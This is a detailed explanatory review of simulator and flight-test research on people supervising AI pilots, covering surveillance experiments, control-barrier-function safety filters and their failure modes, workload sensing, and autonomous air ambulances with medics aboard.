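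### Did the analysts know less when the software avoided the ships?

At high load, 70.3% of participants passed the situation awareness question with Waypoint, compared with 44.4% with Collision Avoidance. There was no such difference at low load.

The obvious explanation is that people stopped keeping track of the armed ships once they no longer had to steer around them. In an October 2024 talk version of *Towards Safe Collaboration*, the researchers said that the operators were less engaged. This explanation also fits what Endsley and Kiris found when they automated a navigation task, and the interviews, in which several participants said how comfortable the avoidance function made them feel.

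The eye-tracking data complicate the idea that participants disengaged. Participants looked at the display just as much with Collision Avoidance as with Waypoint. They also looked at it for longer at high load than at low load, yet passed fewer questions. They may still have disengaged, since people can look at a display without taking in what it shows.

The researchers also suggest that the high-load task was too much for people to do while monitoring the AI pilot. This could explain low awareness in general, but it doesn't easily explain why awareness was lower with Collision Avoidance, which removed a job from the analyst and had the lowest average rating for mental demand.

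A duller explanation is the one raised earlier, that the versions came with different questions. *Towards Safe Collaboration* gives these examples:

| Load | Waypoint | Collision Avoidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | How many purple targets appeared? | How many red boats had large rings around them? |
| High | How many red targets appeared? | Which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships? |

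In the bottom row, an analyst using Waypoint at high load had to steer around every red ship, so they had a reason to remember how many there were. The job did not require them to know which quarter of the map was emptiest, and the ships were moving the whole time. An analyst could have followed every threat perfectly and still failed that question. However, a guess would be right about one time in four, so the question was not harder in every respect.

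The sample is also small. The two percentages correspond to 19 and 12 passes among 27 people, who each answered one question per trial. Agbeyibor and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014 from a statistical model that uses all the trials. A simple comparison of 19 with 12, which ignores that the same people flew both trials, gives a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. But if each version of the AI pilot came with its own question, no statistical test can separate the effect of the software from the effect of the question, however small the p-value. The researchers could have avoided this by asking the same questions in every condition or by rotating them among participants.

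So the drop from 70.3% to 44.4% is weak evidence that automatic avoidance makes people less aware. The idea is still plausible, and the best support for it in this experiment is probably that some participants let the aircraft fly into danger. Those flights are more relevant than the questionnaire answers, since none of the four example questions was about whether the aircraft was about to enter a ring.

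The experiment's most hopeful result is that, at high load, awareness was highest with Search Optimization, where the analyst had to review each proposed search pattern and accept or reject it. The researchers conclude that involving people in decisions becomes important when the work speeds up, which agrees with the earlier research on keeping people active. But the same caution applies here, because Search Optimization also had its own awareness questions. It also left analysts to steer around the armed ships themselves. Nobody tested a system in which the software avoids the danger and the person approves the route, though a designer would presumably want that combination.

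In the follow-up, the software instead adjusted to the analyst. While an eye tracker showed the analyst looking at the display, the aircraft could fly faster and pass closer to the rings. When the analyst looked away, it became more cautious. Missions lasted 241 seconds on average, only 5% longer than with Waypoint, and the aircraft took almost no damage. This worked well for saving time, but the design treats looking at the display as a sign of good situation awareness, which the first experiment gives some reason to doubt. The aircraft would fly faster and closer even for an analyst who was staring at the screen but missing everything.

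### Who trusted the AI pilot

Trust seemed to depend on what people already knew about AI. Agbeyibor reports that participants with AI experience tended to be very skeptical of the AI pilot, while those with none overestimated its ability and trusted it too much. The inexperienced group then tended to be less satisfied with its performance, which fits with their higher expectations.

This pattern comes from what people said, and only six of the 27 had any AI experience. The researchers don't report whether the over-trusting participants were the ones who let the aircraft fly into danger. If they were, a short briefing on what the software cannot do might prevent some of these failures; otherwise, it would mostly change how people talk about the AI pilot.

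Participants who experienced a failure of the avoidance function said that they trusted the AI pilot less afterwards. *Towards Safe Collaboration* presents this as calibration, meaning that people adjusted their trust to match the system's actual reliability. The evidence shows that trust fell, but not that it fell to the right level. Participants completed the trust questionnaire only once, after the last trial, so there is no earlier measurement to compare it with, and a person who has just watched the software fail may go from trusting it too much to trusting it too little. Learning from failure is also dangerous outside a simulator. After flying into a ring, the analysts could adjust their opinion and start the next trial, but a real crew might not survive.

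The researchers found no significant relationship between how much people trusted the AI pilot and how well their missions went. This is weak evidence that trust made no difference, because the analysis compared each person's trust with their total time and damage over all eight trials. It therefore combined a version of the AI pilot that deserved some trust near armed ships with three that made no attempt to avoid them. With 27 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to count as significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. In the 2024 talk, Agbeyibor and colleagues concluded that good teamwork, which included trust, went with better missions "on all scales", but the paper reports no significant link for trust, awareness, perceived performance or the number of points people clicked.

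Most participants said that in real life they would let the AI pilot handle general navigation but would hesitate to trust it with precise flying close to enemy ships. Some of them still trusted it with such flying in the simulator, most likely because they were in no physical danger. They lost points if the aircraft was damaged, but an analyst in a hurry might reasonably accept some damage to finish sooner. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues warn that novices may take threats less seriously than experienced operators do, adopt odd strategies, and find the work harder than a trained analyst would. Real missiles would make people watch the rings more closely but would also frighten them, and nobody knows how well a frightened analyst classifies ships while checking on an AI pilot. The simulated aircraft was also simple, with flight dynamics the researchers call unrealistic, so analysts never had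 to work out whether an unfamiliar noise or a sudden drop was turbulence or a fault.

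## Safety filters that keep the aircraft out of danger, and how they fail

The software that steered the surveillance aircraft around armed ships, and occasionally let it fly into range of one, is a *safety filter*. It checks each command from whatever is flying the aircraft and changes any unsafe ones before they reach the flight controls. Engineers call this run-time assurance.

A filter works the same way wherever a command comes from, which makes it attractive for an aircraft without a pilot. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) note in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* that engineers often use filters to supervise controllers whose safety is hard to verify, such as those that use machine learning. If engineers can prove that the filter will stop dangerous decisions, they don't have to prove that the AI pilot always decides well.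 A medic who cannot take over would benefit greatly from such a proof, so it is important to know the conditions under which it holds.

### How a control barrier function works

The designer begins with a function *h*(*x*), where *x* is the aircraft's state, such as its position and speed. The function is positive when the aircraft is safe, zero at the edge of danger and negative beyond it. The safe set is every state with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0, and the filter must keep any aircraft that starts in this set from leaving it.

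Waiting until *h* reaches zero would be too late, because an aircraft arriving at the edge at full speed would go straight through. The filter therefore limits how fast *h* may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from danger, *h* is large and the aircraft may approach quickly. The permitted rate shrinks along with *h*, and at the edge *h* is not allowed to fall. Even if the aircraft always approaches as fast as the rule permits, *h* decays exponentially and never reaches zero.

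A function *h* is a *control barrier function* only if, in every safe state, the aircraft has at least one command that satisfies this condition. The surveillance aircraft's silent failures came from states where it had no such command.

The last step is to choose a command. If û is the command that the AI pilot requests and *u* is the one that the filter sends, the filter solves

$$\min_{u}\ \|u-\hat{u}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{dh_i}{dt}\ge-\alpha h_i\ \text{ for every hazard } i$$

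The filter takes the commands that satisfy the condition for every hazard and sends the one closest to the request. If the request is already safe, the filter sends it unchanged.

### One ship

Suppose an aircraft is near a stationary ship whose weapons reach 6 km. The aircraft can hover and can change its speed and direction instantly. Let *d* be the distance to the ship in kilometers, *h* = *d*² − 36, and α = 0.02 per second. These numbers are for illustration and are not the values the Georgia Tech researchers used.

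Since *h* changes at 2*d* times the rate at which *d* changes, the condition puts a ceiling on the closing speed *v*, in kilometers per second:

$$v\le\frac{0.02\,(d^2-36)}{2d}$$

| Distance (km) | *h* | Highest permitted closing speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 28 | 35 |
| 7 | 13 | 19 |
| 6.3 | 3.7 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

The speed ceiling applies only to motion toward the ship. Suppose that at 7 km the AI pilot requests 60 m/s on a course 45 degrees to one side of the ship, which is about 42 m/s toward it and 42 m/s sideways. The closest safe command cuts the speed toward the ship to 19 m/s and keeps the sideways speed, so the aircraft curves around the danger zone. If the AI pilot requests a course straight at the ship, the filter only slows the aircraft, which slowly approaches the edge of the zone and never goes around it. The filter does not plan routes, which is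 probably why the Georgia Tech team paired it with the path-finding algorithm A*.

Missions may have taken longer with automatic avoidance because, as the table shows, the filter starts to slow a fast aircraft several kilometers before the danger zone. Doubling α would double every speed in the last column, so α sets how cautious the filter is.

An airplane that cannot hover has a harder problem, because it cannot obey a ceiling of zero by stopping and must turn away in time. Molnar and colleagues needed more elaborate functions to make their filter use acceleration, pitch and roll together. In their simulations, the filter kept an airplane clear of another aircraft and a geofence (a boundary drawn on the map) at the same time.

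### Two ships and no safe command

If two such ships approach the hovering aircraft from opposite sides at 15 knots (7.7 m/s), and it is midway between them, it closes with both at 7.7 m/s. Moving toward one ship increases the closing speed with that ship. Flying at right angles to the line between the ships changes neither closing speed at that instant, because the aircraft is moving neither toward nor away from either ship. It therefore cannot get both closing speeds below 7.7 m/s.

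When each ship is 7 km away, the ceiling is 19 m/s, and the aircraft can safely hover or drift toward either ship at up to 11 m/s. At 6.3 km, the ceiling is 6 m/s and no command satisfies the condition for both ships, so the optimization has no solution.

The aircraft is not yet in danger, though. If it accelerated sideways at 3 m/s² up to a speed of 60 m/s, it would stay at least about 6.2 km from both ships. The filter fails while the aircraft can still escape because its condition depends only on the current state. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that most filters of this type don't preview the path ahead. A planner that looked a few minutes ahead would have left the gap earlier.

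Agbeyibor and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method needed the ships to be far enough apart that only one barrier constrained the aircraft at a time, and it did not guarantee a solution if danger zones overlapped or closed in on the aircraft. Yet in the high-load scenario they crowded the area with moving ships and put a barrier around each one. The guarantee did not cover those conditions, so the flights did not reveal a flaw in the mathematics.

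The guarantee also depends on how the aircraft is modeled. The example assumed instant changes of speed, but real aircraft have limited power and take time to turn. An engineer can cap the filter's commands at what the aircraft can do, or relax the safety condition so that a solution always exists. Molnar and colleagues point out that either method removes the formal guarantee. More advanced methods can handle these limits, but the team left those to future work and tuned its simulated controllers to keep commands reasonable.

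Finally, the filter needs data on every hazard. In the surveillance simulation, it received each ship's location and the size of its danger zone. A real aircraft would have to rely on its sensors. If they miss the obstacle on the medic's landing zone, the filter has no *h* for it and would let the aircraft descend onto it without breaking any of its rules.

### What should happen when the filter has no solution

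The surveillance aircraft kept flying toward the danger zone. Relaxing the condition by the smallest possible amount would be only slightly better. It would stop the aircraft from drifting toward either of the two ships, but if the AI pilot had requested a hover, the aircraft would stay between them until the danger zones reached it. A safer design keeps an escape maneuver ready and continually checks that it would still work.

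The crew also needs a warning, preferably before the solution disappears. If the aircraft hovers between the ships, this happens when they are about 6.4 km away, and the danger zones reach it some 50 seconds later. That could be enough time for an attentive analyst, but a faster hazard would leave much less. Software could sound the alarm earlier by tracking how much freedom the aircraft has left. In the example, the drift the filter permits falls from 11 m/s to zero in just under 80 seconds.

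An analyst needs to know that the aircraft has stopped avoiding ships and which directions are still open, perhaps shaded on the map, rather than that an optimization has failed. A medic has no equivalent decision to make and mainly needs warning of a sharp turn, so they can hold on and secure the infant's equipment. The ground supervisor should get the same alert. But none of these people should be the only safeguard, because under Bainbridge's rule, failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response.

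Designers can also give the people aboard time to confirm that a waypoint is usable. In *Prescribed-Time Control Barrier Functions for Semiautonomous Navigation*, Jimenez Cortes and Coogan propose a filter that starts a timer when the aircraft comes near a waypoint and keeps the aircraft outside an inner boundary until the time is up. The filter gradually relaxes its condition as the deadline approaches. In a simulation with three waypoints, the mission finished sooner with this filter than with a fixed barrier that switched off at the deadline. The safety theorem again assumes that the optimization always has a solution, and Jimenez Cortes and Coogan say it does if the waypoints are far enough apart.

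This would give the medic a chance to look at the landing zone. But the barrier disappears at the deadline even if nobody has looked, so a lack of response counts as approval. Requiring the medic to approve the landing would protect better against the obstacle, but it could keep the aircraft circling with a sick infant aboard while the medic is too busy to answer. Letting the ground supervisor approve it too would help, if the supervisor's camera view is good enough to show the obstacle.

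### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter with a built-in escape maneuver in five flights of the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, at Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2024. As far as they know, nobody had used control barrier functions, the method behind the filter, on a full-size airplane before. A human pilot flew, and the filter checked the pilot's commands. The researchers also designed the filter to supervise AI pilots, which can fly the VISTA, but none did in these tests.

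The escape maneuver is a level turn through 180 degrees. The filter repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began that turn now. If it could complete the turn without breaking a limit, its current state counts as safe, and *h* measures how much margin it would have. The filter then sends a blend of the pilot's command and the command for the turn:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{turn}},\qquad\lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

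The constant β sets how suddenly the filter steps in. If β is 1, the turn makes up 5% of the command when *h* is 3 and about half when *h* is 0.7. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1, so the pilot's command has no effect.

This filter doesn't have to solve an optimization problem, so it can always send a command. If a hazard appeared so suddenly that the aircraft was already outside the safe set, the filter would command the full turn. The aircraft would then be turning away from the hazard, though possibly too late to avoid it.

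During the tests, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force (the load that pilots feel in turns and pull-ups). The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. In one geofence test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll toward the restricted airspace, and the filter kept the aircraft flying alongside the boundary. The researchers count all 14 test points as successes.

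The aircraft still exceeded its g limits by fractions of a g, because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the model predicted. The model treats the aircraft as a single point flying in still air. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the filter. In some tests it also lost speed rapidly. The filter did not control airspeed, and the researchers suggest limiting pitch in future versions to prevent these losses. A nurse, unlike a test pilot, cannot be relied on to notice and correct falling airspeed.

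A pilot who is determined to cross a boundary probably gives worse commands than a medic who taps the wrong place on a map, so in that way these tests were harsher than flights with an untrained crew would be. But the pilot could also take over from the filter, and did so at the end of one test. The boundaries were fixed and the filter had them from the start, with no moving ships or other aircraft to avoid. The tests also did not examine whether someone who cannot fly would understand why the aircraft had turned away from the hospital, or would make things worse by repeating the request.

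The escape maneuver would need to change for an ambulance as well. In one test, the filter banked the jet to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle produces nearly 4 g, which a fighter pilot can tolerate but a newborn in an incubator should not have to. A 25-degree bank produces only 1.1 g, but at 60 m/s it increases the turn radius from about 100 meters to about 790 meters. The filter in an air ambulance would therefore have to start the turn much earlier, and over a city there might not be enough space.

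### Adjusting the margin to the operator's attention

Safety margins cost time, as the surveillance experiments found. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues tried to win some of it back by changing α according to where the operator was looking:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=k\,\alpha_0\,s$$

Eye-tracking glasses supply *s*, which is +1 while the operator looks at the surveillance display and −1 otherwise. The filter keeps α between α₀, the constant value that the ordinary filter uses, and 100α₀. In this experiment, α₀ was 0.1 and *k* was 5. If the rate is per second, an operator has to look at the display for about 20 seconds to raise α from the bottom of this range to the top.

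In the example with one ship, a hundredfold increase in α would raise the speed ceiling at 7 km from 19 m/s to about 1,900 m/s, which is too high to limit this aircraft. The filter would not slow an aircraft flying at 60 m/s until it was 30 meters from the danger zone. These figures do not apply to the simulated aircraft in the experiment, which followed a different model, but they show what α does. In theory, the aircraft stays out of the danger zone whatever value α has, but in practice a high α leaves little room for errors in the model or for an aircraft that takes time to slow down.

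The participants, five of them licensed pilots, finished their missions almost as quickly with the attention-tunable filter as with none, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.73). Workload on the NASA-TLX was highest with no filter and lowest with the ordinary one, so the attention-tunable filter saved time over the ordinary one but added some work for the operator. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues expected it to demand more vigilance than the ordinary filter because the aircraft flew faster and maneuvered more.

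Whether tracking attention contributed to the improvement is less clear. The ordinary filter used the lowest value of α that the attention-tunable filter could reach, so the attention-tunable filter was never more cautious than the ordinary one and was usually less cautious. A filter with a higher fixed α might have saved just as much time without eye tracking. The researchers could have tested this by adding such a filter, or one that varied α at random. Without that comparison, the experiment shows only that a less cautious filter saved about two minutes with little extra damage, in scenarios that kept the ships well apart.

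The gaze rule also counts some useful work as inattention. Participants had to report each enemy ship by radio, but looking at the radio panel or out of the window counted as not paying attention. The same rule would slow the medic's aircraft near hazards whenever the infant needed care. Slowing down is a reasonable default if the delay is short, but the infant may need the most care when the flight is most urgent.

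When the operator looks away and the rule tightens, an aircraft that has built up speed under the relaxed rule needs room to slow down. α falls gradually, which helps, but Jimenez Cortes and colleagues assume that a safe command always exists while the rule tightens and leave the proof for later. They also accept that nobody can guarantee a completely fail-safe system in realistic operations, even if such a guarantee is possible in theory for simplified ones.

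### Estimating workload from the body

Where people look is a poor indicator of how hard they are working. According to Georgia Tech's summary, Agbeyibor's dissertation used heart rate, breathing and eye tracking to estimate the workload of the person aboard, so that an aircraft could adjust its behavior to that person's state. In a machine-learning analysis, these measures, taken together, differed significantly between high and low workload.

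A significant difference across many measurements does not mean that software can tell how one person is doing at a given minute. Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to classify pilots' workload in simulated flights from variations in the time between heartbeats. Their best model was right about half the time when it used all the measures, and 66.67% of the time after they selected the most informative ones.

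Suppose a monitor is right two times out of three, whether or not the person is overloaded, and a medic is overloaded for six minutes of a one-hour flight. On average, the monitor would catch four of those six minutes. It would also raise a false alarm in 18 of the other 54, so fewer than one in five of its alarms would be real. An aircraft that changed its behavior at every alarm would mostly be responding to false ones.

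More data would help, but part of the problem is that people's bodies respond differently to the same workload. In the attention experiment, the pupils of 19 of the 21 participants widened under the higher load. Agbeyibor and colleagues cite earlier warnings about small samples, differences between people and the lack of a clear "ground truth". Researchers usually know how hard they made the task, but not how hard a particular person found it. A medic's heart may also race from fear or from giving chest compressions, and pupils respond to the cabin lights.

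The harm from a wrong estimate depends on how the software uses it. An error does little damage if the software holds back a routine message because the medic seems busy, but it could do a lot if the software reduces the distance from a hazard because the medic seems alert.

Automation can also distort the workload measurement used to limit it. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) studies filters that limit how much automation helps a pilot by keeping the pilot's workload within set bounds. A fault in the automation changes how the aircraft flies and therefore the pilot's workload, which can shift the bounds until they allow the faulty commands. The paper proposes setting the bounds from a calculation of what the workload would be if the pilot were flying without help. In a simulated F-16 task, a fault that multiplied the automation's commands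 by 35 increased the pilot's tracking error by 77%. With the new filter, the error was 13% lower than with no automation.

Their filter always has a solution because it can switch off the automation and let the pilot fly. It also measures workload from the pilot's control movements and assumes the pilot is well trained. The medic has no flight controls, so the filter could not measure the medic's workload this way, and switching off the automation would leave nobody flying the aircraft.

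## Simulator tests of medics aboard a self-flying ambulance

The surveillance analysts did all their work on one map display, which also showed where the aircraft was going. A medic, however, is treating a patient in an incubator or on a stretcher, and has to look away from the patient to check the AI pilot's screen. Georgia Tech researchers have studied this conflict in two simulator experiments, a preliminary one with ten people and a later one with 22. They concluded that medics can care for a patient and keep an eye on the AI pilot, though the AI pilot did all the flying.

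### Ten medics and a logging task

The participants in the preliminary study that Agbeyibor describes included nine emergency medical technicians and one doctor. None had experience flying aircraft or programming AI. The team accepted anyone who had trained in the past ten years, so some may have been out of practice. The four scenarios were a baseline flight, an obstacle on the landing zone, a weather emergency and a patient emergency.

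As a stand-in for medical care during the flight, the medic logged the patient's heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure in response to frequent on-screen prompts. Each entry took four button presses plus the typing. The researchers recorded how long the medic took to press the first button after a prompt, how long the whole entry took, and how often entries contained errors. As the scenarios became more complex and workload rose, the medics began to perform worse on the task and rated their own performance lower. Agbeyibor gives the direction of these changes but not their size.

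The delay before a medic first presses the screen matters most for flight safety, because medics would probably take about as long to respond to an alert from the AI pilot as to a logging prompt. If a medic with a deteriorating patient takes a minute to reach the screen, a question about the landing zone has to appear well over a minute before the aircraft commits to landing.

When the patient is stable and the weather is the problem, slow logging suggests that the aircraft is taking attention away from care. But when the patient is getting worse, a medic who ignores the prompt and clears the infant's airway is doing the job properly. The tests included no comparison flight with a human pilot, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown came from dealing with an AI pilot and how much from having a harder flight.

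The researchers saw that the AI pilot influenced the medics but could not easily classify this as over-reliance. Their caution makes sense, because following the software's advice is a mistake only when the advice is bad. The blocked landing zone looks like the only one of the four scenarios where a medic who trusted the software would go wrong.

### What the medics asked for

In answers to open-ended questions, participants asked for speech control, a clearer view of how the AI pilot made its decisions, and an AI pilot trained on the medical context and its critical phases.

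Speech control would help a medic who is squeezing a ventilation bag and has no hand free for a touchscreen, but speaking commands still takes attention. Medics may already be talking to each other or to the receiving hospital. John Wade, who has worked in helicopter ambulances, describes this as routine in Yates's *Cabin control* (2026). Helicopters are also noisy enough that crews wear hearing protection as standard. The AI pilot would have to repeat any important command, such as a change of hospital, and wait for the medic to confirm it, which would use up some of the time that speech saves.

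The request for medical training reflects something a human pilot can do without much thought, which is to put off a turn after hearing over the intercom that the medic is about to insert a breathing tube. Saeed Assiri, a critical care specialist at McGill University, told Yates that intubation is among the riskiest periods of a transport. The MIT Aerospace Physiology Lab complains that patients currently count as "cargo" and calls for autonomous aircraft that take account of patients' physiology.

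Some care leaves no attention for the aircraft. StatPearls, an online medical reference, explains that continuous, high-quality chest compressions by hand are realistically impossible in most helicopter ambulances. Trying would require at least one crew member to unbuckle, and a sharp turn by a safety filter could then throw that person across the cabin. StatPearls advises crews to plan in advance for a cardiac arrest, so that they can concentrate on the patient instead of choosing a destination. This approach would suit an AI pilot. The medic could agree before takeoff that the aircraft will go to the nearest suitable hospital if the infant's heart stops, and then trigger the plan with one word or button. That would probably do more to reduce the conflict between treating the patient and dealing with the aircraft than making it easier to talk to the AI pilot during a resuscitation.

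A second medic would help too. The Georgia Tech scenario has one medic, but StatPearls describes a typical flight crew as two people, most often a nurse and a paramedic. One of them could deal with the AI pilot for most of the flight, though both would be busy when the patient was sickest.

### What it means to do the job "effectively"

The 2025 study kept a medical emergency and added three aircraft problems: an empty fuel tank, a miscalibrated pressure sensor and an engine failure. Doda and colleagues conclude that "novice medical professionals could effectively execute medical evacuation operations" with an AI pilot, even in unforeseen circumstances. Based on response times, they also report differences in how medics perceive and manage various emergencies. Only the abstract is freely available, and it gives no response times, error rates or definition of success.

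The scenarios can't have required flying skill, because the helicopter flew itself and the medics had no aviation training. The abstract doesn't specify who did what in each emergency, but there are few ways to divide the work without a pilot. The table shows a plausible division.

| Emergency | What the automation has to do | What a medic could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | Work out arrival times at each hospital and fly there | Treatment, and the choice of hospital |
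| Empty fuel tank | Calculate the remaining range and land within it | How long the patient can wait, and what care is needed on the ground |
| Miscalibrated pressure sensor | Detect the bad reading and fly without it | Little, unless the screen lists steps to follow |
| Engine failure | Control the descent and land | Securing the patient and equipment, and calling for help |

In the last two rows, the medic is close to being a passenger. Aircraft use air pressure to measure altitude and airspeed. Many of NASA's airline crews were slow to notice bad airspeed readings, so a medic is unlikely to notice them. After an engine failure, a single-engine helicopter needs the right control movements within seconds to keep its rotor turning. Under Bainbridge's rule, that response has to be automatic.

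"Effectively" therefore most likely means that the medics cared for the patient and responded sensibly to the AI pilot while it flew competently. This is useful to know, since a medic might have frozen or stopped caring for the patient to watch the screen. But none of the four emergencies was a failure of the AI pilot, unless the bad sensor misled it. The circumstances were also unforeseen only to the medics, since the people who built the scenarios had planned them.

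The 2025 list also leaves out the obstacle on the landing zone, the emergency in which a medic was most likely to save the aircraft by spotting the danger. The study therefore provides more evidence on whether medics can keep working during an aircraft emergency than on whether they can help prevent an accident.

The preliminary study's standard of success appears to have been low. Agbeyibor reports that the participants completed their missions and that their errors did not indicate "severe incapacity to function". An error well short of incapacity, such as one wrong digit in a blood pressure reading, could still lead to the wrong treatment.

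Neither study is large enough to rule out frequent failures. Even if all 22 medics in the later study had succeeded, that would be weak evidence of reliability. With a failure rate of one in eight, 22 medics would still have about a 5% chance of all succeeding. The patients were also simulated, and there is little evidence from real emergencies. AOPA reports that a North Carolina paramedic has flown to two live emergency calls, but she was travelling to her patients, not treating them in the air.

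### The right to call off a flight

Medical crews already contribute to flight safety without piloting the aircraft. Many air ambulance services follow a rule known as "three to go, one to say no". As StatPearls describes it, the pilot and the medical team must all agree that a mission is within set safety limits, and any of them can call it off for any reason without having to justify the decision. According to a description quoted in Premium on Safety (2020), the rule is the industry standard, and a pilot cannot launch until everyone agrees that they have dealt with the risks.

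The pilot still does most of the analysis. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Helicopter Air Ambulance Equipment, Operations, and Training Requirements* (2014), the pilot in command must assess the weather, obstacles, fuel and crew fatigue before the first leg and sign a worksheet. The FAA's *Fast-Paced Flights, High-Stake Decisions* notes that this planning often takes less than ten minutes and that these flights almost always have a single pilot. The medics need either a preflight briefing that covers emergencies and communication with the pilot or at least eight hours of training within the previous two years.

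A right to refuse a flight is only useful if people feel able to use it. A federal investigation, covered by Vertical, found that pilots and crew at one US operator, Survival Flight, had come under pressure to take risky flights. The National EMS Pilots Association's *3 Layers of Protection* defines pressure to include pushing any team member to fly when they feel too tired or stressed to do their job safely.

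Medics can also help in flight. AirMed&Rescue's *Should HEMS crew receive pilot training?* (2018) describes a January 2018 flight on which the pilot fell ill and stopped answering the medical crew. He had already engaged the autopilot. The paramedic reached the cockpit and assisted him while the nurse contacted the company's control center, and the pilot managed to land in a rice field. On another flight, an engine warning light came on and a paramedic went through the emergency checklist with the pilot, but had trouble finding the right page.

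*Medical crews learn to auto-pilot helicopters in event of pilot incapacitation* (Parsons, 2020) describes how a Virginia hospital service prepared its crews. If the pilot collapses, they press two autopilot buttons to hold altitude and heading, set the engine power, and select a safe height above the mountains. Next they signal an emergency, call for help and turn toward a landing site. They treat the pilot only after these steps, so the aircraft takes priority over the patient even though the patient is the only person aboard who can land it. With an AI pilot, the medic would no longer need to do most of this, and would only call for help and agree on a landing site.

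### Saying no when there is no pilot

Before takeoff, software can easily preserve each crew member's right to refuse by not starting until everyone has confirmed, and a nervous medic may find it easier to press a button than to disappoint a colleague. Deciding that a flight should go ahead is harder. In today's crews, one of the three people who agree to a flight is the pilot, who can judge the weather and the aircraft. If only two medics are asked, their agreement shows that they are willing to fly but is little evidence that the flight is safe, so someone qualified on the ground would have to approve it as well. US operators with ten or more air ambulance helicopters already have control centers whose staff check the pilot's risk analysis and monitor flights, and these staff would be an obvious choice for the job.

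Removing the pilot also removes a safeguard against flying out of sympathy for the patient. Baumgartner, DiDomenica and colleagues (2023), in *Human Factors in Helicopter Air Ambulance Operations*, report that pilots face pressure to fly because of the patient's condition. Accepted practice is therefore to tell pilots about that condition only after they have accepted or rejected the flight. An AI pilot that understands the medical context, as the medics requested, could undo this safeguard. Even without sympathy, the software could repeat the problem if it were designed to accept smaller safety margins to improve the patient's chances. A better design would set weather and fuel limits without patient data, then use that data to choose among the options within those limits. The person on the ground who approves the flight could also decide before learning how sick the patient is.

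Saying no is harder in the air because an aircraft cannot simply stop. A medic can tell a human pilot "I don't like this", and the pilot can ask why, look outside and decide whether to climb, turn back or land. A medic using a touchscreen needs a command that turns the same unease into a maneuver. A single abort command could make the aircraft hold clear of obstacles during an approach or divert to the nearest suitable site during cruise, with the software choosing the path in both cases. The command should not require a reason, because a medic who sees something on the landing zone may not have time to describe it.

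The AI pilot may sometimes be right to refuse a medic's request to abort a landing. If the battery will not last for another circuit, abandoning the landing could be more dangerous than continuing. The medic would then need to hear the reason at once, and the ground supervisor would need to know that someone aboard had objected. But if the software can overrule the medic whenever it calculates that continuing is safe, the medic will be unable to abort when the sensors have missed a danger.

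Designers also have to decide how an AI pilot should interpret silence from the crew. AirMed&Rescue warns that one crew member may notice worsening conditions but hesitate to speak, while another takes the silence for agreement. A human pilot who hears nothing from the back can ask again or turn around and look. An AI pilot may be unable to tell why nobody answered, so it should pass the question to the ground supervisor.

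## Simulator tests of how much training non-pilots need

A medic has to know before takeoff what the AI pilot will do if nobody answers it, if it refuses a request, or if someone presses abort. Researchers have studied how people learn this separately from how they learn to steer an aircraft. The steering studies had no AI pilot and tested simplified vehicle operations, in which conventional automation makes an aircraft easier to fly by hand. They are relevant to the medic's flight because a designer might give the people aboard simple controls as a backup.

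### Steering with simplified controls

A helicopter pilot has to make constant small corrections to stay in one place. With simplified controls, the person moves a stick to command a result, such as a certain rate of climb, and a computer works out what each rotor should do. When the person lets go in a hover, the aircraft holds its position and height.

*Flight Simulation-Driven Research into Simplified Vehicle Operations for Urban Air Mobility* (Chakraborty, Comer and colleagues, 2023), an FAA-funded study at Auburn University, compared two layouts of such controls. In the airplane-style layout, the right-hand stick makes the aircraft climb or slide sideways, and twisting the top of the stick makes it turn. The left hand sets the speed. In the helicopter-style layout, the left hand controls climbing and turning, and the right-hand stick moves the aircraft forward, back and sideways.

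Five flight instructors, nine licensed or student pilots, and seven people with no pilot training flew both layouts on separate days. The non-pilots all came from Auburn's aerospace engineering department, so they probably knew more about aircraft than most nurses do. Everyone had access to a narrated training video and then had about ten minutes of free flight. They then flew five hovering exercises, such as sliding sideways for 400 feet or circling a pole while facing it, and a short air taxi mission from takeoff to landing.

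All three groups completed the tasks. After each task, participants answered questions that the researchers converted into a Cooper-Harper rating, a standard measure of how easy an aircraft is to handle. The scale runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable), and 7 or more means the workload was too high to do the task adequately. The table gives average ratings.

| Task | Airplane-style: instructors | Airplane-style: non-pilots | Helicopter-style: instructors | Helicopter-style: non-pilots |
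| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climb 25 feet and return | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Turn on the spot | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Slide sideways | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Circle a pole | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Hover over a target | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Take off and speed up | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Landing has no row because the published averages contradict each other: the average for all participants is worse than the average for every group.

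With the airplane-style layout, non-pilots gave worse ratings than instructors on all six tasks. With the helicopter-style layout, they gave better ratings on five of the six. The groups are so small that this could be chance, but the instructors' airplane habits are a plausible reason. All of them had learned on airplanes and none had flown helicopters. One kept pulling back on the right-hand stick to control height, although in the helicopter-style simulator that stick controlled forward speed.

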